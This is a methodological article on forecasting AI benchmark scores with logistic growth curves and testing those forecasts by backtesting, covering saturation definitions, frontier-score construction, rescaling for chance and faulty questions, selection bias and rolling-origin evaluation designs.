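# Testing growth-curve forecasts of AI benchmark scores against past data

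## What a growth-curve forecast predicts and what testing it means

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets people compare AI models with each other and over time. Scores on many benchmarks stay low for a while, then climb steeply, and then flatten out near the top. A growth-curve forecast fits an S-shaped curve to the scores so far and extends it to predict future scores and the date by which the benchmark will have little room left for higher ones.

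Scores on GPQA Diamond have followed the whole growth curve. The benchmark has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Each has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% around the time the benchmark came out, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). By July 2026, all nine models in the results table of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), scored between 92.0% and 94.6%.

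A benchmark history is the set of dated scores that models have obtained on one benchmark. Forecasters mostly work with the frontier score, the best score any model has obtained up to a given date. A weaker model released later does not lower it, so a plot of the frontier score against time rises in steps and never falls.

Each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is worth about half a point, so the best and worst of those nine models are about five questions apart. The sampling error of a single score near 94% is about 1.7 points (the square root of 0.94 × 0.06 / 198), so the test can hardly rank them any more. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as this loss of power to tell the top models apart, close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow, and reports it in nearly half of 60 benchmarks. A forecast needs a cruder definition that gives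 a date, so the saturation date is the first date on which the frontier score reaches a threshold the forecaster has set in advance. The examples below use 90%, though the right threshold varies by benchmark.

### The logistic curve and its crossing date

The commonest growth curve is the logistic:

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(-k(t - t0)))

Here y(t) is the score at time t, with time in years.

L is the ceiling, the score at which the curve levels off. It can be below 100% because benchmarks contain mistakes. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, at one point knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the benchmark's problems. It allowed for errors in 10% when it estimated how much of the test was solvable.

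t0 is the midpoint, the date on which the curve stands at exactly half its ceiling. Up to that date it accelerates; afterwards it slows.

k is the rate. The easiest way to read it is through the ratio y / (L - y), the points already gained over the points still to gain. That ratio grows by a factor of exp(k) every year. With k = 2 it grows about 7.4-fold. The rate also fixes the steepest slope, which is kL/4 points a year, at the midpoint.

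*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to expect scores to follow this shape. Its model assumes that a score rises roughly in line with a model's capability, except where the test is far too hard or far too easy for it. Every model has a capability number, every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the score is a logistic function of slope × (capability - difficulty). In the paper's fit to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the capability of frontier models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. If capability rises linearly with time, the formula gives the logistic curve above. Its rate k is the benchmark's slope multiplied by the yearly gain in capability, and its midpoint is the date on which frontier capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Assuming a constant k therefore partly means assuming that AI developers will keep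 improving their models at the same pace, which can't be established by studying the benchmark alone.

To find when the curve crosses a threshold s, set y(t) equal to s and solve for t:

s = L / (1 + exp(-k(t - t0)))

exp(-k(t - t0)) = (L - s) / s

t = t0 + (1/k) ln(s / (L - s))

The last line has a solution only if s is below L, so a curve with a ceiling of 89% never reaches 90%.

Take an invented benchmark with a ceiling of 95%, a rate of 2 per year and a midpoint at the start of 2025. The threshold is 90%, so s / (L - s) is 90/5 = 18. The natural logarithm of 18 is 2.89, and half of that is 1.45. The curve crosses 90% about 1.45 years after the start of 2025, in mid-June 2026. Its course at half-year steps is:

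| Date | Score on the curve |
|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 11.3% |
| Mid-2024 | 25.5% |
| Start of 2025 | 47.5% |
| Mid-2025 | 69.5% |
| Start of 2026 | 83.7% |
| Mid-2026 | 90.5% |
| Start of 2027 | 93.3% |

The invented benchmark has no guessing floor. On a test like GPQA Diamond, the curve starts from a floor F of about 25%. The logarithm in the crossing formula then becomes ln((s - F) / (L - s)), and t0 is the time when the curve is halfway between the floor and the ceiling.

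### From a curve to a usable forecast

A single curve predicts a single date for reaching a given score, and that date is unlikely to be exactly right. The curve's three parameters are estimates from a short history, and the ceiling is especially hard to estimate before scores begin to level off. The highest score also rises in jumps, whenever a developer releases a better model. A useful forecast therefore assigns probabilities to a range of scores and dates.

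Suppose a forecaster in mid-2025 is unsure of the invented benchmark's ceiling and assigns the probabilities below to four possible values. The rate and midpoint stay fixed and the jumps are left out to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. A real forecast would let everything vary together.

| Ceiling | Probability | Score in mid-2026 | Crosses 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 95.3% | early February 2026 |
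| 95% | 40% | 90.5% | mid-June 2026 |
| 92% | 25% | 87.6% | late November 2026 |
| 89% | 15% | 84.8% | never |

The first two rows have the score at 90% or more in mid-2026, so the probability of that is 60%. The probability that the saturation date has arrived by mid-2026 is also 60%. Since the frontier score never falls, "the score on date t is at least s" and "the score crossed s on or before t" are the same event. A forecast of scores and a forecast of dates therefore describe the same distribution. Because the last row gives a 15% chance that saturation never happens, the average saturation date is undefined, and the forecaster has to report a median (here mid-June 2026) or the probability of saturation by a stated day.

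Benchmark builders will look at the first row of that table, because a one-in-five chance that the old test is finished by February may be reason enough to start on its replacement now. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and proposes successors that all take more time and money to make than the old question sets did. Benchmarks also guide deployment decisions and inform regulation, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, so companies and regulators that rely on a benchmark have reason to care how long it will remain useful. Some forecasts concern abilities that matter for safety. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits sigmoids to predict how AI agents will do on three benchmarks, covering software repair, hacking exercises and AI research engineering. Someone preparing safeguards against AI-assisted hacking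 would want to know the chance that models pass a given score before the safeguards are ready, which a best-guess date does not provide.

Public forecasts are often much looser than this. Frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% that July, the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, extended the line on the chart and predicted, half in jest, that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year. He gave no threshold, probability or test setup, so no later score could have tested the forecast properly. The setup makes a great difference on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported the same month that some systems might already have passed the benchmark with the help of a harness,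 extra software around the model that the official scores exclude. By the loosest reading, the forecast may already have been true when it was published.

### Fit, accuracy, calibration and the simpler rival

The usual way to test a forecast that is specific enough to be wrong is a backtest. The tester picks a past date, called the forecast origin, fits the curve using only the data available by then, and compares its predictions with the scores that followed. People who say a growth curve "works" may mean any of four things, and a forecast can succeed in one of these senses but fail in another.

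**Fit** is how closely the curve passes to the points that the forecaster used to draw it. Forecasters routinely report it because they can calculate it without waiting for new results or setting data aside. For example, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compares its candidate curves by their error on the data used to fit them, because so few AI models were available. It acknowledges that its comparison with a rival exponential curve is not rigorous, because its own curve has more parameters.

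A growth curve can fit past scores well and still give a wrong forecast, as GPQA Diamond shows. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a logistic curve to the benchmark's eight frontier points up to December 2025. The logistic scored 16.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises both misfit and extra parameters (lower is better), against 29.6 for a straight line. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 92%. Krakauer made no forecast from it, but extending it would have implied that no model would ever reach 93%. Seven months later the best score in OpenAI's table was 94.6%, which is only about five questions above the ceiling but already past 93%.

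**Accuracy** is how close the predictions come to held-out data, meaning scores that the tester did not use to fit the curve. If the frontier on the invented benchmark is 88% in mid-2026, the curve's prediction of 90.5% is off by 2.5 points. A small error in the score can still mean a large error in the date, because the curve flattens near the top. The curve takes eight days to rise from 47% to 48%, around its midpoint, but five weeks to rise from 89% to 90%. An error of a point or two can therefore shift the predicted saturation date by months.

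**Calibration**, unlike either of these, uses the stated probabilities. It is the agreement between those probabilities and observed frequencies. About 80% of a forecaster's 80% ranges, for example, should contain the outcome. Testing calibration takes many forecasts, because a single outcome inside an 80% range could reflect either skill or luck.

A forecast can be calibrated and still be useless. Suppose that in a large collection of past benchmarks, 80% of frontier scores lay between 20% and 93%, and a forecaster issues that same range for every new benchmark, ignoring the benchmark's own history. As long as new benchmarks resemble the old ones, about eight in ten outcomes will fall inside the range, so the forecasts will be calibrated. But for a benchmark whose frontier already stands at 84%, most of the range covers scores that the frontier can no longer have. This forecast lacks **sharpness**,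 the narrowness of its ranges. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so a forecaster can achieve it just by issuing narrow ranges. A range of 90% to 91% for mid-2026 is sharp, but if only three in ten such ranges contain the outcome when eight in ten should, the forecasts are badly miscalibrated. Among calibrated forecasts, the sharper one is more useful.

Last, the tester compares the curve with **something simpler**, called a reference model. A growth curve has three estimated parameters and a theory behind it, so it should predict better than a rule with neither. The simplest such rule is that the frontier score will stay where it is. Suppose the invented benchmark stands at 93.3% at the start of 2027, exactly as the curve predicted. The curve predicts 94.4% for the middle of that year, and the actual score is 93.8%. The curve's error is only 0.6 points, but it is still larger than the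 0.5-point error from assuming no change.

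## Preparing the benchmark histories

A raw leaderboard is rarely suitable for these tests. It may mix scores from different setups, leave out benchmarks that people gave up on, or include results that nobody knew at the time. Before fitting a curve, the tester has to choose the benchmarks, date the scores, separate the setups, build the frontier score and rescale it. They also have to decide what will count as saturation.

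### Choosing the benchmarks

The tester should write down a rule for including benchmarks before looking at any of their curves. Someone who looks at the plots and keeps the S-shaped ones removes the cases where a growth curve would fail. A written rule can introduce the same bias less obviously. For example, "all benchmarks that have passed 90%" excludes every benchmark that stalled at 60%, so a forecaster who always predicts saturation will eventually be right about every benchmark in the test. A better rule is "all benchmarks that had at least five record scores, spread over at least a year, by the forecast origin", because it uses only information available at that time.

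Even that rule keeps only a minority of benchmarks. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing for *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. To sort the curves by shape, the researchers required at least five entries over at least a year, and 654 benchmarks qualified, about 17% of the collection. Some of these used several metrics, so there were 1,079 curves, of which 460 most resembled steady growth, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before a sudden burst. During such a flat stretch, a forecaster has almost no information for estimating the growth curve's midpoint, so a tester who drops these histories as oddities makes the growth curve look better than it is.

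The remaining benchmarks are also unrepresentative in a way that affects saturation dates, because those with long histories are the ones that stayed useful. Developers lose interest in a test that has become too easy, and researchers may abandon one on which nobody makes progress. Suppose ten benchmarks come out in the same month. Four reach 90% after one year, three after two years and three after four, so the median time to saturation is two years. If the tester requires eighteen months of history below 90%, the four fastest drop out and the median rises to three years. In this example, survivorship bias favours forecasters who expect slow progress.

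Public databases can have this selection built in. Epoch AI began its own evaluations with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, partly because neither was saturated yet. That makes sense for tracking the best models, but a tester who uses the database inherits the selection. Most of the missing histories can't be recovered. The tester can, however, report how many benchmarks each condition removed and avoid applying the results to brand-new benchmarks as if the sample were complete.

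### Dating the scores and separating the setups

Each score needs both the model's release date, which gives its position on the time axis, and the date the score became public, which determines whether a forecaster at the origin could have used it. These dates can be far apart. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that most frontier scores come from the developers themselves and that independent checks follow weeks or months later. Epoch AI also tests older models and links every result to the model's release date, according to its *Benchmarking hub update*. A file downloaded today may therefore contain a score dated early 2024 that was not available until later.

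The records below are for another invented benchmark, a multiple-choice test with four options per question.

| Model | Released | Score published | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 January 2025 | 10 January 2025 | standard | 52% |
| B | 3 March 2025 | 20 May 2025 | standard | 61% |
| C | 15 April 2025 | 15 April 2025 | standard | 58% |
| C | 15 April 2025 | 2 June 2025 | with web search | 70% |
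| D | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | standard | 66% |

In the standard setup, the frontier score rises from 52% to 61% in March and 66% in August, and model C never holds the record. But a forecaster on 1 May 2025 did not yet know model B's score and would have seen the frontier rise from 52% to 58%, so a backtest from that date has to use those two scores. If the tester also includes the run with web search, the frontier jumps to 70% in April and model D no longer sets a record. Progress then appears to stop after April, even though scores in the standard setup kept rising.

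Differences of this size occur in practice. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The model scored about 33% with a simple scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts) and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it. The paper therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% for the simple scaffold and 87% for the best available. The higher forecast used scores from both the simple scaffold and public leaderboards, so some of its upward slope may come from better scaffolds. That is fine for predicting the best published score, but it would exaggerate how fast the models themselves are improving.

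Scores for the same model can differ a lot even on a plain question-and-answer test. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024 had a claimed score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings, but couldn't say exactly which ones because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperature (the setting that controls randomness).

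One evaluator's results can also change over time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which covers the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark, records in its changelog that the models' token budget (the amount of text they may process) increased tenfold in November 2025. Epoch AI reran only some recent, strong models with the new budget, so a rise in the frontier around that date may partly reflect the extra budget. In January 2026, it found faults in two problems and adjusted several published scores. A tester should keep both the original and corrected scores, because a forecaster working before the correction had only the original.

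### Building the frontier score

The tester now sorts the scores from one setup by release date and keeps those that set a record. Papers differ on whether to include ties. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* keeps a score unless an earlier model did better, so it includes them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) keeps only scores higher than all previous ones. The difference matters most near the top of a benchmark, where ties are common. Including them adds flat points at the end of the history, which can lower the fitted ceiling.

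Epoch AI repeated its analysis with three other versions of the data. One used only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. Another repeated the best score so far for each day until a new record replaced it. The third drew straight lines between records to give a value for each day, so that frequent releases would not by themselves look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held in all four versions. The straight lines need care in a backtest because each one depends on a later score. On 1 May 2025, for example, nobody could have drawn a line from model B's score to model D's, because model D was still three months away.

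The frontier score is a running maximum, so it never falls, and a score that was too high stays in the history until a higher one replaces it. The frontier score also moves in jumps, so a smooth curve will usually be a little above or below it even when the curve has the trend right.

A running maximum also tends to overstate ability, because it picks out lucky scores. Suppose five models would each answer 88% of questions correctly in the long run, and each takes a test of 200 questions. The standard error of one score is 2.3 points (the square root of 0.88 × 0.12 / 200). The highest of five independent scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value, or about 90.7%. The running maximum would probably pass a 90% threshold even though none of the models is that good. In practice the models face the same questions, so their scores tend to err in the same direction and the effect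 is smaller.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of this effect on real leaderboards by repeatedly drawing random samples of tasks and ranking the models again on each sample. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified were tied at 79.2%, a score that was too high by an estimated 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The largest corrections, 3.1 and 3.9 points, were for two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each. Halving the inflation requires roughly four times as many tasks.

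A forecaster of published scores should not simply subtract these corrections. Xu and colleagues estimate how well a model would do on the wider population of tasks from which the benchmark came, while the forecaster is trying to predict another maximum on the same tasks, which will also partly reflect luck. The estimates also leave out the luck of a particular run, because they take each model's answers as given. That luck can matter. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in each of two runs on FrontierMath's hardest tier but solved partly different problems. Counting a problem as solved if either run solved it gives 17%. A developer who reports the best of many runs will usually beat one who reports a single run, so the record of the setup should include the number of runs.

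Finally, the errors are not independent. If model B's 61% included three percentage points of luck, the frontier stays three percentage points too high on each of the 151 days until model D comes out, and model D has to beat the lucky score to count as a record. A daily series from 10 January to 1 August has 204 values but only three records. Treating the 204 values as independent when fitting a curve will make the standard errors roughly eight times too small (the square root of 204/3) and the forecast ranges far too narrow.

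### Rescaling for guessing and faulty questions

A score of 40% means different things on a four-option test and on one where guessing earns nothing. To compare the two, or to fit them with a curve that runs from 0% to 100%, the tester rescales each score:

rescaled score = (score - chance) / (maximum - chance)

Chance is the score a random guesser would expect. The maximum is the score a perfect model would get, allowing for faulty questions. On the invented test, chance is 25%. Suppose that 4% of its questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. A perfect model loses those, so the maximum is 96%. (A random guesser still matches the wrong answer a quarter of the time, so chance stays at 25%.) Model D's 66% becomes

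(66 - 25) / (96 - 25) = 41 / 71 = 57.7%

Rescaling lowers Model A's score from 52% to 38.0% and widens the gap between the two models from 14 points to 19.7. The standard errors grow by the same factor of 1.41, so the rescaled scores are no more precise.

Some rescaled scores fall outside the range. Yi-34B-Chat, an open-weight model, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, which is worse than guessing. Epoch AI explains that the model often failed to give its answers in the required format. Its rescaled score is -13% if the maximum is 100%. For one of the measures in its study of acceleration, Epoch AI set negative scores to zero. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids the problem by not rescaling the scores and instead including each benchmark's guessing floor in the curve, like F in the earlier crossing formula.

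Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model, uses both parts of the formula. According to *Included benchmarks*, the index rescales each benchmark's scores so that chance performance is zero and, where the error rate is known, the highest possible score is one. For the first version of FrontierMath, it uses error rates of 43% for Tiers 1-3, the main set, and 40% for Tier 4.

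The error rates found in FrontierMath are far higher than expected when the benchmark came out. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, and that Epoch AI estimated the overall rate at 7%. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The second version followed in June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of 350.

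Gemini 3 Pro's rescaled score depends heavily on the assumed error rate. The model got 38% on Tiers 1-3 of the first version. Guessing adds almost nothing to scores there, so the rescaled score is 38% divided by the maximum possible score. The same answers give 41% (38/93) with the original 7% error rate and 67% (38/57) with the 43% rate. A backtest from January 2026 should use the lower rate, which is what people believed then. The corrected version also needs a separate history, because joining its scores to the old ones would create a jump caused by the corrections rather than by better models.

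The 43% adjustment assumes that models score zero on faulty problems. If they sometimes get credit for these problems, the true maximum is above 57% and the rescaled scores are too high. An error in the maximum can also shift a predicted saturation date considerably.

Anyone reusing the index's data should note which version of its rules they follow. In September 2026, Epoch AI excluded models with fewer than four benchmark scores. By 1 December, Epoch AI's *Methodology* required at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling, though a model that qualifies keeps its other scores. It also changes scores of exactly 0% to 0.1% and exactly 100% to 99.9%, because the index's statistical model can't handle the extremes. For each benchmark, the index uses a model's best score across settings such as thinking effort. This suits a measure of what models can do at their best, but a tester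 who wants one consistent setup has to use the scores from individual runs.

### Deciding what counts as saturation

A fixed threshold is the simplest definition, and it works best on the rescaled score. Models could not have reached a raw score of 90% on the first version of FrontierMath if they earned nothing on its faulty problems. On the invented test, a threshold set 90% of the way from chance to the maximum corresponds to a raw score of 88.9%.

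Another definition of saturation is closeness to an estimated ceiling, for example reaching 95% of it. This depends on an accurate estimate. If the ceiling comes from the growth curve under test, the forecast affects how it is scored, and a curve with too low a ceiling will date saturation too early. Ceilings estimated from models' results can also be too low. By pooling many runs, Epoch AI estimated that models of the time could solve at most 70% of FrontierMath problems, but better models may exceed that cap.

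Under the third definition, a benchmark is saturated when it can no longer tell the top models apart. Akhtar and colleagues measure this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. They convert this ratio, R, into an index, exp(-R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. They call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

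GPQA Diamond makes a good example. In their data its best score was 87.7% and its fifth-best 82.9%, a gap of 4.8 points. Their formula uses the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. With 198 questions, the standard error is

√((0.877 × 0.123 + 0.829 × 0.171) / √198) = 0.133, or 13.3 points

R is 0.36 and the index is 0.88, which counts as high saturation. The three definitions disagree about the same benchmark:

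| Definition | Rule | Saturated with a best score of 87.7%? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | raw score of 90% | no |
| Closeness to ceiling | 95% of Krakauer's fitted ceiling of 92%, which is 87.4% | yes |
| Loss of power | index of 0.7 or more | yes |

A fixed threshold is the most practical choice for forecasting a date, because a frontier score that has crossed it cannot fall back. A benchmark's loss of power to distinguish models can reverse, because a single model that pulls far ahead of the rest opens the gap again. Measuring this loss also requires scores from several models, which many histories lack for earlier dates. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies a related idea to single questions, counting a question as saturated when the three most capable models of the previous half-year all answer it correctly. This shows how much of a test is saturated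 before the total score nears the maximum, but it requires question-by-question results.

Akhtar and colleagues assembled 60 text-based benchmarks. They reviewed 61 reports by major AI developers, kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least five of them, and added others from highly cited papers and from searches to fill gaps, such as a lack of multilingual tests. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks and at least 0.9 for 14.

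The figure of nearly half depends heavily on the formula. Using the number of questions instead of its square root lowers GPQA Diamond's index from 0.88 to 0.16. Across the whole sample, that change left only 18% of benchmarks in the same saturation band, out of five, although their ranking changed little. The index also ignores how high the scores are. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%. The researchers call this stagnation, meaning that the top models are bunched together but may still have room to improve. So the 29 benchmarks include some that a forecaster would not want to count as finished.

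Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant on its own. Age had a more consistent effect in a regression that also included test size, popularity and other features. These results compare different benchmarks at one moment, so they can't show how fast any one of them saturated. Survivorship bias may also weaken the trend, because old benchmarks that saturated and dropped out of developers' reports were less likely to be sampled.

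Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, and this also held in the regression. Part of this effect comes from how the index is calculated. If the number of questions quadruples and the scores stay the same, R² doubles and the index is squared, so a benchmark at 0.80 falls to 0.64 and no longer counts as highly saturated. A larger test can separate models that a smaller one can't, but its frontier score won't necessarily take longer to reach 90%.

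## Designing the backtest

After preparing the histories, the tester must choose which scores the forecaster may use and which to hold out, and this choice determines what a good result means.

### What to hide

The tester can hide every benchmark's scores after a cutoff date. For example, with twelve benchmarks and a cutoff at the start of 2025, the forecaster fits curves to the scores available by then and predicts the scores for the next two years. This shows whether the method can predict later scores on benchmarks that its designer already knew and may have used to tune it.

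Hiding whole benchmarks tests whether the method's assumptions carry over to a new benchmark. Forecasters often use other benchmarks to choose a typical growth rate, a likely range of ceilings or a width for their forecast ranges. The tester sets these using eleven of the twelve benchmarks, applies them to the one left out, and repeats this until each benchmark has been left out once.

Doing both at once comes closest to real use, because someone forecasting a new benchmark at the start of 2025 had only its first few scores and the other benchmarks' scores up to that date. The invented benchmark from earlier has a ceiling of 95%, a rate of 2 and a midpoint at the start of 2025. Suppose the forecaster knows the ceiling and the midpoint and borrows only the rate from the other eleven benchmarks. Their typical rate is 1.2 in their scores up to 2025, but 1.8 in their full histories, because progress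 later sped up.

| Source of the borrowed rate | Rate | Forecast for mid-2026 | Error (actual score 90.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full histories of the other benchmarks | 1.8 | 89.0% | 1.5 points |
| Their scores up to the start of 2025 | 1.2 | 81.5% | 9.0 points |

A backtest that hides the target benchmark but uses later scores from other benchmarks understates the forecast error by a factor of six. Nobody could have made that forecast at the time, because those later scores did not exist.

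Statisticians who study measurements from many places over time use the same three designs. *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (2024) calls them leave-time-out, leave-location-out and leave-location-and-time-out. In the backtest, each benchmark takes the place of a location.

The cutoff between training and test data has to fall on the same calendar day for every benchmark. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) warns that one series can reveal another's future when their dates don't line up. This can easily happen if the tester aligns benchmarks by age instead of by date. The third year of a benchmark released in early 2023 is 2025, so its third-year scores come from models that a forecaster at the start of 2025 had never seen.

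### Why random deletion is too easy

A common test in machine learning is to delete scores at random, fit the model to the rest and predict the missing ones. For most of the deleted scores, the model has seen both earlier and later scores, so it is filling gaps instead of forecasting. Hewamalage and colleagues list this among the standard objections to random splits of a time series.

Gaps in a frontier score are particularly easy to fill because the score never falls, so a missing value must lie between its neighbours. Suppose the tester deletes the invented benchmark's mid-2026 score. The scores half a year before and after it are 83.7% and 93.3%. A straight line between them gives 88.5%, which can't be wrong by more than 4.8 points and is wrong by 2.0. But a rule that fills gaps well can be useless for forecasting. A forecaster at the start of 2025 who extended a straight line through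 the last two half-yearly scores, 25.5% and 47.5%, would have predicted 113.5% for mid-2026.

*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (2017) reports the same problem in ecology. In its simulations and case studies, random splits underestimated the error, while holding out whole blocks gave estimates closer to the true error. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues also caution that holding out blocks can force a model to extrapolate beyond the range of its data, which overstates the error if the aim is only to fill gaps. Forecasting benchmark scores requires such extrapolation anyway.

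Hewamalage and colleagues accept random splits for models that predict each value from the few values before it, provided the errors show no leftover pattern over time. This exception does not cover a growth curve fitted to calendar dates, because the curve predicts each score from its date.

### Rolling the origin forward

A test from a single origin can mislead. Documentation hosted by the R Project points out that a poor model may beat a better one just because an outlier or a sudden jump fell in the test period. Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, recommends moving the origin forward, re-estimating the model each time and using several test periods. For benchmark histories, the procedure is:

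1. Before fitting anything, write down the rule for including benchmarks, the origins, the horizons (how far ahead to forecast), the minimum history and the measure of error. The example here uses twelve benchmarks, a six-month horizon and four origins: 1 July 2024, 1 January 2025, 1 July 2025 and 1 January 2026.
2. At the first origin, rebuild the data as they stood that day, using only scores already public and leaving out later corrections. Recalculate the frontier scores and the rescaling.
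3. Set aside benchmarks with too little history, and record which ones.
4. Refit everything: the curves, any assumptions shared between benchmarks, and the width of the forecast ranges.
5. Forecast the score at each horizon, with probabilities. Do the same with the reference models.
6. Save the forecasts, then look up the actual scores and calculate the errors.
7. Store one row per forecast, with the benchmark, origin, horizon, data version, frontier score at the origin, forecast, outcome and error.
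8. Move to the next origin and repeat from step 2.

In step 6, the tester should allow time for late results. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* left out figures first published in the last two weeks before its data cutoff because they might still change. Independent benchmark results can take months to appear, so a wait of about three months is safer here.

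Epoch AI followed a similar procedure in its study of whether AI progress had accelerated. It required at least four or five data points for each curve, then added one observation at a time. It measured errors at the next data point and over the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose six months as the main horizon in advance. Choosing in advance matters because a tester who picks the horizon after seeing the results can usually find one at which a favourite curve wins. Errors at different horizons also need separate averages, because forecasting a year ahead is much harder than forecasting the next release.

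In step 4, the tester has to refit the three parameters of each curve. If the method uses a general measure of capability calculated from many benchmarks, the tester has to recalculate that too, as Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did in the backtest behind their forecasts for AI agents.

If a backtest uses every possible origin, a few long histories can dominate the average, because the number of forecasts grows faster than the length of the series. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used every possible origin for the costs of 53 technologies, which gave 8,212 forecasts. Each forecast used the five most recent yearly changes, so a series of T years allowed (T - 6)(T - 5)/2 forecasts, or 10 for ten years of data and 105 for twenty. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving every technology equal weight left their conclusions much the same. A benchmark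 tester should make the same check, or average within each benchmark first.

### How much of the past to keep

As the origin moves forward, the tester can keep all the earlier scores (an expanding window) or drop the oldest ones (a sliding window). An expanding window is usually better for growth curves because benchmark histories are short and the early scores show where the curve began to rise. If a sliding window held only three scores, a three-parameter curve could fit them exactly, leaving no residuals from which to estimate the forecast's uncertainty.

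The argument for a sliding window is that old scores may reflect a pace of progress that has ended. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divided open-weight models into four periods, fitted sigmoid curves to one period and tested them on the next. The curves used the amount of training computation to estimate the score that 98% of models should stay below. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below that limit was within two percentage points of 98%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, newer models beat the limit more often than the curves predicted. The paper tested only amounts of computation within the range covered by the earlier period, so it checked whether the relationship was stable over time but not whether the curves hold outside that range.

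A tester who tries several window lengths and reports the best one has tuned the method on the held-out data. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Inoue and Rossi, 2011) instead evaluates forecasts over a range of window lengths and summarises all the results. For a dozen short histories, it is enough to report the expanding window as the main result and one sliding window, chosen in advance, as a check.

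### Grouping results by how much of the curve was visible

Forecasts differ most in how much of the curve the forecaster could see, and an average over all of them hides this difference. Before the midpoint, very different curves can fit the same scores. In the table below, the first curve is the invented benchmark, and the second has a ceiling of 60%, a rate of 2.2 and a midpoint in August 2024.

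| Date | Ceiling of 95% | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Start of 2024 | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| Mid-2024 | 25.5% | 25.4% |
| Start of 2025 | 47.5% | 41.3% |
| Mid-2025 | 69.5% | 52.1% |
| Mid-2026 | 90.5% | 59.0% |

The curves stay within half a point of each other up to mid-2024, but two years later they are more than 31 points apart. On a test with 200 questions, the sampling error of a score near 25% is about 3 points, so no fitting method could identify the right curve from scores up to mid-2024.

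Epidemiologists ran into this problem in 2020. *Predictability* (2020), a study of whether anyone can forecast an epidemic's turning point, fitted a model to case counts up to 29 March. The model's 95% range extended from a flattening outbreak to continued exponential growth. *Rational evaluation of various epidemic models based on the COVID-19 data* (2020) compared several S-shaped curves on Chinese data and found that none gave a reliable forecast for Shanghai before the inflection point.

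The best method can also change over time, so the one with the best overall score may be the wrong choice for part of the period. In *Retrospective evaluation of short-term forecast performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks*, which covers the 2022–2023 mpox outbreak, a flexible statistical smoother had the lowest average errors while cases were rising. From the peak onwards, models that treated the outbreak as several overlapping waves did better on most measures.

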